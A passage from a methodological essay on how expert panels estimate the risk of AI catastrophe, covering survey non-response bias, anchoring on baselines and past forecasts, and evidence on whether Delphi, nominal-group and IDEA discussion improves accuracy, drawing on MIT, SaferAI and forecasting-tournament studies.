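The groups that replied most often also gave the highest estimates. Müller and Bostrom think people were more willing to answer someone they knew, and they had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so worry may not explain why those groups replied more. Whatever the reason, the uneven response rates raised the average. The mean across all replies was 18%, but it drops to about 12% if each group is weighted by the number of people invited. Even that figure depends on the assumption that the 26 Greek researchers who replied think like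 the 224 who didn't.

Later surveys started from a more clearly defined population, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept its questionnaire to 12 minutes and did not mention the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views would have less reason than usual to reply. It got answers from 21% of those contacted, then compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contacted 2,652 authors. Its respondents had fewer influential papers than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, but it found no sign of serious bias.

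Such comparisons are reassuring only if people's views on risk correlate with the traits compared. In the invented field, the worried and unworried experts could have the same ages, nationalities and citation counts, in which case comparing those traits would not reveal that the panel's average estimate is twice what it should be.

The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, its organisers emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, which they consider normal for a survey of this size. They described the subject vaguely. They also paid $50 per reply because a pilot had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate. They checked for response bias and found none large enough to matter much. Respondents gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16%, that future AI advances will cause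 human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

However, 85% of the population did not respond, so the replies alone are compatible with almost any share among all authors. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome a chance of at least 10%. Suppose the figure was 40%. The share among all authors could then be anywhere from 6% (0.15 × 40%), if no non-respondents would have answered this way, to 91%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but only information about the non-respondents' views could narrow the range.

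Respondents who had thought more about AI risk before the survey tended to give higher estimates. An invitation that mentions AI risk is likely to attract more of these people, and organisers of a three-round Delphi on AI risk can hardly avoid mentioning it.

### Who joined the MIT panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 members in four ways. They emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track only the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. That would leave 109 members (40% of the panel) who came through the public form and the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those calls and did not respond.

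Members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most of them (228) had both. These requirements keep out people who know little about the subject, but they probably also favour people who worry about AI, even before any invitations are sent. A student who looks into AI risk and concludes there is little to fear will usually choose another career. The same is true of any field that studies a danger, and it doesn't mean the people in it are wrong.

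Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. They add that panel members may have been especially worried about the risks in their own areas of expertise, which were the only risks they rated. Selection could therefore have raised the estimates both through who joined the panel and through who rated each risk.

AI systems that are hard to interpret had the most members claiming expertise, at 163, and environmental harm had the fewest. Dangerous capabilities had 120, and weapons and cyberattacks had 84. Because a different group rated each risk, some of the differences between the 24 averages may reflect differences between the groups. All 272 members did answer one question that covered every risk, picking the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question, but only twentieth for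 severity among members who claimed expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that members may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that they had harms in mind that the severity scale didn't capture. Organisers could investigate this by also asking each member to rate two randomly chosen risks outside their expertise.

The panel was also mostly Western and heavily academic. Of the 211 members whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America, 17 were from Asia and two were from Africa. Of the 227 whose employer is known, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. Staff at these companies often know about models that nobody outside has seen, but they also have a financial interest in how dangerous people think AI is.

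Saeri and colleagues considered using generalist forecasters but chose specialists, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accepted that the resulting probabilities might be less well calibrated. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited both groups, gives an idea of how much this choice can matter.

### Specialists and superforecasters

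The tournament's specialists gave higher estimates than its superforecasters for almost every threat, but the size of the gap varied a great deal.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
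| Natural causes, such as asteroids, lead to human extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

The organisers recruited the specialists by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks and by asking their professional networks to forward the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on forecasts. The median for AI came from only about 30 AI specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 42% of all the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity.

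One possible reason for the gap is that specialists know more about AI. They did better than superforecasters on the AI questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Both groups underestimated this progress. On average, specialists had given the outcomes that occurred a 25% chance, and superforecasters had given them 10%.

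Knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants who forecast best were neither more nor less worried than the others. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when better knowledge should also have made a difference. The groups had fairly similar expectations about the technology, with specialists expecting advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, but they disagreed much more about its consequences. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Such growth depends on how companies and governments use AI, which people who train models may not be especially good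 at predicting.

People's decisions about whether to take part could have widened or narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. Three superforecasters told Karger they declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, superforecasters in general are even less worried than the ones in the tournament. But the most worried experts may also have declined, because they preferred to spend those months reducing the risks. Karger is less concerned about this possibility because the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys. That resemblance is only weak reassurance, since the earlier surveys may have attracted the same kinds of people.

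A reader commenting on the institute's announcement proposed another form of selection. Forecasting tournaments are a normal hobby for superforecasters, but a specialist who signs up for one may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could end humanity. Organisers could check this with a personality test. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which is some evidence that general outlook matters. Expertise in AI wouldn't explain this pattern unless participants thought AI would make the other dangers worse, which Karger considers possible.

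The groups may also reason differently. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Humanity has never gone extinct, so this approach leads to low estimates. This difference would also explain why the groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, since anyone can take their frequency from the geological record. That agreement counts against the theory that specialists inflate every small probability. But base rates are much less helpful for a new technology, because the rate depends on what the technology is compared with. Very few past inventions have threatened humanity, whereas many species have died out after a more capable one arrived.

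We can't tell from the tournament how much each of these explanations contributes. Organisers partly determine the result when they choose the panel. If everyone held their group's median view, a panel of 80% AI specialists and 20% superforecasters would average 2.5% for extinction from AI, and a panel with the proportions reversed would average 0.9%.

Choosing the most eminent people in each field is unlikely to help. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions, and then tested them. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings predicted performance poorly. Burgman and colleagues recommend defining expertise broadly. Their questions had answers that could be checked, so the finding may not carry over to AI catastrophes, but there is no better evidence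 that a famous professor's estimate deserves more weight than a junior researcher's. A low bar for entry, like the one in the MIT study, therefore seems sensible. Organisers who want to give some members more weight can test their accuracy directly.

### Reducing the bias

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he would have liked to start with a defined population, for example 2,000 people chosen by a clear rule, and invite a sample of them. Readers would then know whom the panel is meant to represent, and the organisers could see which kinds of people declined. Choosing that population is hard. People who publish at AI conferences know the technology, but many have never studied its risks, while a list of AI risk researchers favours people who are already worried. Random invitations also don't solve non-response. In the invented example, the organisers invited the whole field and still got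 an average twice as high as it should have been.

They could, however, ask the non-respondents. In that example, 840 people declined, and their average estimate is 5.3%. Suppose that the organisers choose 100 of them at random, ask for a single number, and get an answer from all of them. They can then expect to learn roughly that average. Weighting it by the 84% of the field who declined, and the panel's average by the 16% who accepted, gives

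0.16 × 13.5% + 0.84 × 5.3% = 6.6%,

which is the right answer. In practice, people who have ignored one request often ignore the next. Müller and Bostrom pursued 28 non-respondents and got three replies, which is too few to show anything. A one-minute question with a generous payment might do better, and it would still cost much less than another round with the full panel.

Organisers may find it easier to ask that question before recruiting anyone, in a very short poll about AI in general sent to everyone on their list. If enough people answer, the organisers learn how common each view is and can use this to set quotas or reweight the results.

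A quota fixes how many members hold each view. The Forecasting Research Institute used one to form a group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics came from the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended most of the worried members. This is a good way to make sure both sides have capable advocates, but an average of the whole group would mean very little. If everyone held their side's median view, the average would be 12.6%, but it would be 5.8% with five worried members and 17 sceptics. Quotas give a representative average only if they match the proportions in the field.

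Inviting equal numbers from each side does not guarantee that a quota will be filled. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, spread its invitations roughly evenly across research areas, but the 53 replies were uneven, and some areas had too few for useful statistics.

Reweighting corrects a panel's proportions after its members have answered. If the organisers of the invented panel know that only 20% of the field is worried, they can count each worried member as 0.4 of a person and each of the others as 1.6, which returns the average to 6.6%. This works only for traits that are related to people's views and whose frequency in the field is known. Weighting by age or gender would not correct the average if worried and unworried experts have the same mix of ages and genders. Weights can also give a few people a lot of influence. If the MIT organisers reweighted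 their panel by world population, its two African members would represent all of Africa.

If organisers report each group's estimates separately, they don't have to decide how much each group should count. This takes little extra work, because they already have the data. Saeri and colleagues could test their suspicion about volunteers by comparing members who nominated themselves with those invited by email. Karger suggests that decision-makers try both the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates and see whether their decision changes. If it doesn't, they can act without settling which group is right. Matt Clancy couldn't set that question aside in his work on the returns to science, because his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

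The smaller a panel is, the more its average depends on who happens to join. Suppose that nine people, as many as in SaferAI's ransomware study, are drawn at random from the invented field. There is a 13% chance that none of them is worried, which makes the panel's average 2%, and a 9% chance that at least four are, which makes it 12% or more. IDEA panels have to be fairly small because their members need to talk to each other, so organisers who want a stable average should run several groups.

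Larger panels reduce this kind of error, but halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. With up to 120 people rating the risk, the MIT panel's interval for dangerous capabilities was still 16.9% to 26.4%. In the invented field, a random panel of 100 would typically miss the true average by about one percentage point, whereas the difference in response rates moves the result by seven points. Once a panel has about 100 members, organisers would do better to spend the remaining money on persuading reluctant experts to answer than on recruiting additional willing ones.

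## Numbers that pull the first estimates

Panel members usually read a briefing before they give their first estimates, and most briefings contain numbers. Even a number that has nothing to do with the question can anchor a later estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

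One explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it only until it seems plausible. Whether they start too high or too low then matters most when they find a wide range of values plausible. Someone who is sure that a figure lies between 9% and 11% will end up in that range whatever they have read. But someone who would accept anything from 0.1% to 20% as the probability of an AI catastrophe might stop at 20% after starting from a higher number and at 0.1% after starting from a lower one, a 200-fold difference. Consistent with this, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that anchors had less influence on people who knew more about the subject.

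Expertise does not remove the effect. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Arizona tour a house and read information packs that gave different asking prices. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. Their valuations moved by 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for students. Estate agents can correct their judgement because they regularly find out what houses sell for, but people estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have had no such feedback.

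Scott Plous ran the closest test on a rare disaster in the 1980s, when he asked people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. People who first had to say whether the chance was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, and those who first considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones.

### A baseline from the organisers

The experts in SaferAI's malware pilot saw from the start a baseline of 25%, the chance of success without AI. Murray and colleagues published the answers of seven experts, two of whom left after the second exercise. For the easiest exercise, five of the seven experts' first estimates were between 25% and 30%. Across all five exercises, 11 of the 29 first estimates were within five percentage points of the baseline, and none was below it. The experts gave these estimates before seeing each other's answers for the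 same exercise.

Two of the first answers were 25.1% and 25.5%. Nobody can judge a criminal group's chances to a tenth of a percentage point, so these experts almost certainly started at 25% and added a little for the AI model.

That is roughly what the organisers wanted. A model that can't get past an exercise that a human team solved in seven minutes probably helps criminals very little. The experts moved away from the baseline when the exercises got harder, and their first answers for the hardest one ranged from 37% to 75%. One expert used the baseline as evidence about the attackers, reasoning that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills that the easiest exercise tested. This inference was sensible because the organisers had left the attackers' expertise vague.

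Answers close to a baseline are therefore weak evidence of bias. A bigger concern is that the baseline was itself a guess by professional forecasters in another study. The pilot's result for the models of late 2024 was 30–35%, which is 5 to 10 points above the 25% baseline, or 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. If the true chance without AI was 10%, the corrected result would be 15–20% if the experts were adding points to the baseline, or 12–14% if they were multiplying it. Organisers could find out which by asking each member how their answer would change if the baseline were 10%.

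Facilitators could also ask members for their own baseline before revealing the official one. If one member would have said 10% and another 40%, they disagree about criminals, but without that question their disagreement could look like one about AI.

### Exercises in rising order

The pilot's exercises came in order of difficulty, and some participants told the organisers that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each one. The first answers of the five experts who completed every exercise show how much their estimates rose.

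| Exercise | Time taken by the fastest human team | First answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 25%, 25.5%, 27%, 30%, 35% | 28.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 27%, 30%, 35%, 42%, 55% | 37.8% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 30%, 30%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 36.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 32%, 35%, 40%, 55%, 60% | 44.4% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 37%, 38%, 65%, 70%, 75% | 57.0% |

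Some increase is logical, because a model that can solve a hard exercise can usually solve the easier ones too. It should therefore be at least as useful to a criminal as a model that can solve only the easier ones. The order is a problem only if it makes the increases too large.

Two of the five experts gave a lower first answer for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, so the experts were not simply adding a few points each time. One of the two explained that Unbreakable was more tedious and required less creativity. But for Frog WAF, the same expert clearly started from the previous answer, writing, "I'll grade it a bit higher than the previous one".

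If members work this way, the number of exercises can affect the result. Someone who starts at 25% and adds five points for each exercise reaches 50% after five. With ten exercises covering the same range of difficulty, they would reach 75%.

In SaferAI's ransomware study, the experts received the descriptions of all the exercises at once, and the total risk implied by their estimates rose steadily as the exercises got harder. Murray and colleagues suspect that seeing the exercises together may have encouraged this pattern. Showing them together does have an advantage, since members know the full range before they answer the first question.

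Randomising the order of the exercises would make some members start too high and others too low, so part of the error would cancel out. Members would still start from their previous answer, but the organisers could compare those who saw an exercise early with those who saw it late. They would need to randomise the order for each person during the private estimates and bring everyone together afterwards. Giving the pilot's two discussion groups different orders would have shown little, because the groups also disagreed about how much the exercises resemble real malware development. A simpler test is to give a few members only the hardest exercise and see whether their answers are lower than those of members who worked up to it.

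### Earlier forecasts in the briefing

Organisers often include earlier forecasts in a briefing so that members don't start from nothing. One reader of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's report counted seven earlier estimates in the material on AI. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI specialists' median for human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the reader doubted that this was a coincidence.

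The other results don't fit a simple pull towards 5%. The superforecasters had access to the same material, and their median was 0.38%, about a thirteenth of that. Some specialists also went much lower than the other specialists. The five who did best when asked to predict other participants' forecasts had a median of 0.24%, according to the institute's summary of the AI results. Neither result rules out anchoring. The superforecasters might have said 0.1% if they had never seen the list, and the reader suggested that they may be better than specialists at resisting anchors.

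It isn't clear whether the list raised or lowered the specialists' estimates. The two best-known estimates on it were the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 and a similar figure from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought that many others saw these as the highest that a reasonable person could give and didn't want to go above them. If the participant was right, the list held some estimates down.

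People also choose 5% without prompting, as in the 2023 survey of AI authors, where it was the median. Specialists who thought like the people who made the earlier estimates would have given similar numbers anyway. To show that the list affected the estimates, the organisers would have needed a comparison group that answered without seeing it.

Past forecasts, like a baseline, are legitimate information, but seven estimates can look like more evidence than they are. The reader believed that most of them came from the effective altruism movement, whose members read each other's work. The estimates also covered different events and periods. Ord's figure was for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential within about a century, which could happen without extinction, and Carlsmith's 5% was for the period up to 2070.

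The easiest improvement is to ask members for a number before showing them the list, and again afterwards. The organisers can then see how much each member moved and ask why. A member who moves from 1% to 4% without giving a reason, such as finding Carlsmith's argument convincing, may have moved towards the other estimates without learning anything.

### Earlier answers by the same member

People can also anchor on their own numbers. In the second and third rounds of the MIT Delphi, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each member's earlier answers to save them a lot of work. For each risk, members judged the severity, the vulnerability and responsibility of seven types of actor, and the vulnerability of 14 sectors. Someone who covered all 24 risks would otherwise have had to enter 912 numbers again in every round.

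The drawback is that doing nothing now counts as an answer. A member who reads every comment and still believes the original figure leaves the same data as one who clicks through without reconsidering. Suppose 30 of 100 members would change their estimate if the box were empty, but only 10 change it when the box is already filled in. The organisers would report that 90% of the panel had stable views, when the right figure is 70%.

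Organisers can easily test whether prefilled answers discourage revision by emptying the boxes for two or three randomly chosen risks per member. If members change those answers more often than the others, some of the apparent stability comes from the form. For the remaining questions, a button marked "I have reconsidered this and want to keep it" would at least require members to decide whether to keep their answers.

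Small revisions can have causes other than filled-in boxes. In the malware pilot, 22 of the 29 second answers were within three percentage points of the same expert's first answer. The experts had little time to revise, and some may have had good reasons to keep their first answers. In the ransomware study, one expert gave identical estimates for a factor at every level of AI ability. The expert may have concluded that greater AI ability makes no further difference to that factor, or may have simply copied the first answer down the page.

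Members of the MIT panel may also have used their answers for one scenario as the starting point for the other. When they assumed pragmatic safeguards, average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest several reasons why some risks fell more than others, including that high estimates have more room to fall. The range is narrow for problems as different as environmental harm and cyberattacks, so many members may have subtracted a standard amount from their first answer. This is only a hint, because averages can hide differences between individuals. Showing each scenario to a different half of the panel would test whether the reduction depends on answering both.

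### Leaving the numbers out

Organisers who worry about anchoring may give members too little information. The MIT team did this when it described its scenario with pragmatic safeguards only vaguely. Suppose half the panel pictures voluntary promises by companies and puts the risk of catastrophe at 18%, while the other half pictures strict laws and says 6%. The average, 12%, is not an estimate of the risk under either policy. The two halves might agree completely about what each policy would achieve.

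In this case, the organisers could have avoided both an anchor and a vague question by naming the safeguards in words, such as compulsory testing before release and a duty to report accidents. Members would then have known which policies to consider without seeing a number that could pull their estimates.

A member can also pay too little attention to a number. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a value for a factor that was only a third of its baseline, although the question was how much AI would help the attackers. The study's baselines drew on threat reports, past cases and a specialist's judgement, so they deserved more weight than a guess. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert had overlooked the baseline. The simulation draws on each of the nine experts equally often, so if the factor was the number of criminal groups, one in nine simulated years would have had far too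 few attackers.

When an answer implies that AI makes criminals less successful, an online form can immediately display the baseline and prompt the member to confirm the answer. The member may have a reason, such as thinking the baseline is too high, and the organisers would want to know it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, a 2010 paper by Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, is the usual evidence for IDEA's four-part question, which asks for the bounds before the best guess. In three studies, specialists in public health and ecology predicted disease rates and the size of marine animal populations. With the four-part question, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but better than in most earlier research.

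The paper is weaker evidence on anchoring. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared the four-part question with a three-part version that fixed the confidence level in advance. Both versions asked for the bounds first, so the comparison can show the benefit of letting experts choose their own confidence level, but not the benefit of the order. The researchers also didn't give anyone a misleading number to resist. A supplied baseline can anchor the bounds as well as the best guess. After reading "25%", an expert may give bounds of 25% and 40% instead of the 5% and 60% they would have given otherwise.

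Organisers should ask members for a private estimate before showing them each other's answers or past forecasts, because answering privately protects members only from numbers they haven't seen yet. In the pilot, everyone answered privately first but already knew the baseline, so this step couldn't protect them from its influence.

Warning people about anchoring is not enough, since Wilson and colleagues found that participants who knew about it in advance still showed it. Asking for counterarguments works better. In an experiment that Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer published in 2000, a customer asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car and suggested a high or low price. The suggestion influenced them much less if they first had to say what might be wrong with it. Panel organisers could easily adopt this by asking every member for one reason why the baseline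 might be too high and one why it might be too low. It is unknown whether this also works for probabilities that nobody can check.

### Measuring the pull with random anchors

Since no remedy is certain to work, organisers should measure how much their own panel's answers depend on the numbers it was given. Telling half the members that the baseline is 15% and the other half that it is 35% would show how to adjust the results if the baseline changed. But it couldn't separate bias from sensible reasoning, because the two halves would be answering different questions and their answers ought to differ.

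A better test gives everyone the same information and varies only the number they consider first. Suppose 120 people, the number who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities in the MIT study, are asked to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. All of them read the tournament's two medians, 0.38% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI specialists. Before estimating, a random half say whether the probability is above or below 0.38%, and the rest say whether it is above or below 3%. Because both groups have the same information, any difference between their estimates that is larger than chance comes from the number they considered first.

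Suppose that the typical estimate is 0.7% in the half that started low and 2% in the half that started high. "Typical" here means the geometric mean, which suits answers that differ by factors of ten but can't handle answers of exactly zero, so the form should ask those members for the smallest probability they would accept. The high anchor is 7.9 times the low one, and the estimates differ by a factor of 2.9. The strength of the pull is

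log(2 / 0.7) ÷ log(3 / 0.38) ≈ 0.51.

A value of 0 would mean that the anchor made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by the same factor as the anchors. In this example, the panel's value was about 0.5.

The test needs a fairly large panel. If individual answers typically lie within a factor of six of the geometric mean, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the halves runs from a factor of about 1.5 to 5.5. This is wide, but it excludes a factor of 1, which would mean no difference. With nine people, as in the ransomware study, the interval would run from about 0.25 to more than 30, so the result would be useless. Small panels would have to repeat the test over many questions or combine their data with other studies.

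The organisers can publish the combined estimate, which is about 1.2% here, with 0.7% and 2% beside it. Combining the halves may not cancel the pulls, since both anchors could be higher than what members would have said on their own. A third group that makes its first estimate before seeing any numbers would show whether they are. The organisers should also compare the halves again after the last round. If the halves still differ after everyone has read the same rationales, the order of two numbers in the briefing has affected the panel's final answer.

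## Feedback and discussion between rounds

After the first estimates, Delphi organisers send members a summary of everyone's answers, while nominal group and IDEA facilitators let members talk. The second estimates are usually closer together than the first, but it is much harder to show that they are more accurate. Nobody can check the accuracy of estimates about AI catastrophes, so the evidence comes from experiments on questions with known answers.

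### How members can improve when the panel doesn't

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. They answer 10, 20 and 60, so their mean is 30. They then see each other's answers, and all three switch to the mean. The members' average squared error falls from 867 to 400, so a researcher who scores individuals will report an improvement. But the panel's mean is still 30, and the one person who was right has switched to a wrong answer.

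This happens because, for any set of estimates,

average squared error of the members = squared error of the mean + variance of the estimates.

When panel members' estimates converge, their average individual error can fall even if the mean estimate stays the same. Researchers therefore have to score the panel's aggregate estimate before and after feedback to find out whether the feedback helped.

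The mean improves if people who are close to the truth move less than people who are far from it. If three members estimate 10, 20 and 60, their mean is 30. If they all move halfway towards the mean, they end up at 20, 25 and 45, and the mean is still 30. If the person who said 10 stays put while the others move halfway, the mean falls to 26.7. If the person who said 60 stays put instead, it rises to 35.

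In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students answered each question five times, and on some questions they saw the others' answers between attempts. Their estimates then moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups' combined estimates did not become reliably more accurate.

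Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had better results in 2017 with 1,360 people in online groups of 40. When each person saw the average answer of a few others, the group's mean became more accurate, because people who started near the truth revised less. When one central person had much more influence than the rest, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

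Panels on AI catastrophe can't count on their more accurate members to hold more firmly to their estimates. People who estimate quantities in a picture may have some sense of how good their guesses are, but someone who has put the risk of extinction at 0.1% or 25% for ten years has never found out how good that estimate was. Their firmness may therefore reflect temperament or reputation more than accuracy.

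### Experiments on Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA

In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues adapted the nominal group technique to probabilities and compared it with three other procedures, in an experiment described in Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978). Participants judged how many times more likely a person of a given height was to be male than female. Some only gave private estimates, some talked before estimating, some exchanged written feedback between estimates, as in Delphi, and some estimated, talked and estimated again, as in the nominal group technique. The nominal groups were the most accurate. The Delphi groups were the least accurate, and their second estimates were no better than their first and sometimes worse.

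Gregory Fischer found almost no difference between the procedures in 1975, when he had people predict students' grades. He thought that Gustafson's way of scoring explained much of the contrast between their results. If one group says that a person is 20 times as likely to be male as female and another says 40 times, their answers differ by a factor of two, but the corresponding probabilities are 95% and 98%. Gustafson's scoring may be more relevant for rare catastrophes, since 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 also differ by a factor of two, and a government might treat them very differently.

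Seaver then ran his own experiment, mainly with graduate students in groups of four. Each group answered general knowledge questions under five procedures: no interaction, Delphi, nominal group, a mixture of the two, and discussion until everyone agreed. For each question, members chose one of two answers and gave the probability that it was right. A member who always said 50% would have scored 0.5, and one who was always certain and right would have scored 1.

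Interaction raised the average member's score from 0.49 to 0.54. The simple average of each group's four private estimates scored 0.562, about as good as anything the groups produced after exchanging views. The same average taken after interaction scored 0.577, a difference that could easily be chance. The nominal groups did best, at 0.599, but the differences between procedures weren't statistically significant either.

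In a second session, members estimated percentages and described their uncertainty as a full distribution. This time interaction did some harm, because members became more certain without learning enough to justify it. The middle half of a well-calibrated distribution should contain the true value 50% of the time. For the averaged distributions, it did so 52% of the time before interaction and 34% afterwards. The true value should have fallen outside the 98% range only 2% of the time, but it did so 5% of the time before interaction and 16% afterwards.

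Other studies are more favourable to Delphi. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, count 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who never interacted, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in one. The abstract of an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), gives the same counts except for a second tie against meetings. In comparisons of Delphi with nominal groups, two studies favour nominal groups, one favours Delphi and three found no notable difference.

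Such counts don't show how large the advantage was. In a RAND experiment counted as a win over meetings, Delphi gave the better answer to 13 of 20 questions, which Seaver calls marginal support. He also notes that the estimates in RAND's experiments generally converged far more than their improvement justified.

Some of the improvement may also come from thinking about a question a second time. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which people who answered again without any feedback did at least as well as Delphi groups. The main evidence on IDEA comes from Anca Hanea and colleagues, who tested the protocol on questions about world politics from a forecasting tournament and reported in 2017 that estimates were more accurate after discussion. Murray and colleagues cite another paper by her team for the same effect. But comparing first and second estimates can't by itself separate the benefit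 of discussion from the benefit of answering again.

Most of these experiments used students, who may have had little relevant knowledge to share. When Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow ran Delphi panels with computing staff and naval personnel in 1971, accuracy rose over the rounds on questions from the panel's own field and fell on the others. An AI risk panel probably falls between these two cases, because its members know a lot about AI systems and cyberattacks but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

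### Why members change their answers

A member may change their estimate because someone has offered a good reason, because most of the panel disagrees with it, or because a confident or senior person does. These influences are hard to tell apart in a table of first and second estimates, since all of them bring the estimates closer together.

Seaver's two-answer questions give an unusually clear view of the majority's influence. The table pools the four procedures in which members interacted.

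| How the group's first answers split | Members who switched to the other answer | Members who kept their answer and became more certain |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 1% | 58% |
| Three against one: the three | 15% | 41% |
| Two against two | 32% | 22% |
| Three against one: the one | 48% | 14% |

Following the majority can be sensible, because three people who agree on a factual question are often right. But members who already agreed also became more certain, as if each of the others had brought new evidence. Suppose four people each put the chance of something at 70%. If they started from even odds and each relied on separate evidence, combining it would justify about 97%. If they all relied on the same report, 70% would still be right. When Seaver combined his members' answers under different assumptions about how independent they were, he got the best scores by treating them as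 almost entirely redundant.

AI risk specialists, who read much of the same literature, may also learn little from seeing that their numbers agree.

Fergus Bolger and colleagues concluded in 2011 that majority opinion was the strongest influence on whether Delphi panellists changed their answers. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told members of a Delphi panel on teacher education that the panel had rated one item highly, and the members then rated it well above average. The experiment shows that organisers can strongly influence a panel's result by reporting a majority that doesn't exist. However, the members were rating goals, so it doesn't show how far false feedback would move a probability estimate.

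Confidence mattered in Seaver's groups too. Lone dissenters who were less certain than all three opponents switched 68% of the time, compared with 20% for those who were more certain than all three. This helps the group only if the more certain members are more likely to be right. Rank can have a similar effect. In 1954, Paul Torrance reported that bomber crews were more likely to accept the correct answer to a puzzle when the pilot gave it than when a gunner did.

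Seeing other members' reasons seems to change panellists' forecasts less than seeing the panel's average does, but to improve them more. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some Delphi members the panel's average, some the other members' reasons without any averages, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved most. Members of the other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate.

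Discussion among people who already lean the same way can also push the group further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated it in Colorado with separate groups of liberals and conservatives, who discussed subjects such as climate policy and recorded their views privately before and after. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, while differences within the groups shrank. Making the final estimate private offers little protection against this, because people have changed their minds.

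### Two groups in the malware pilot

The two expert groups in SaferAI's malware pilot worked from the same material, so their answers can be compared directly. The table, computed from Murray and colleagues' published estimates, shows each group's mean, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets. Group A had four people and Group B had three until one member of each left after the second exercise.

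| Exercise | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
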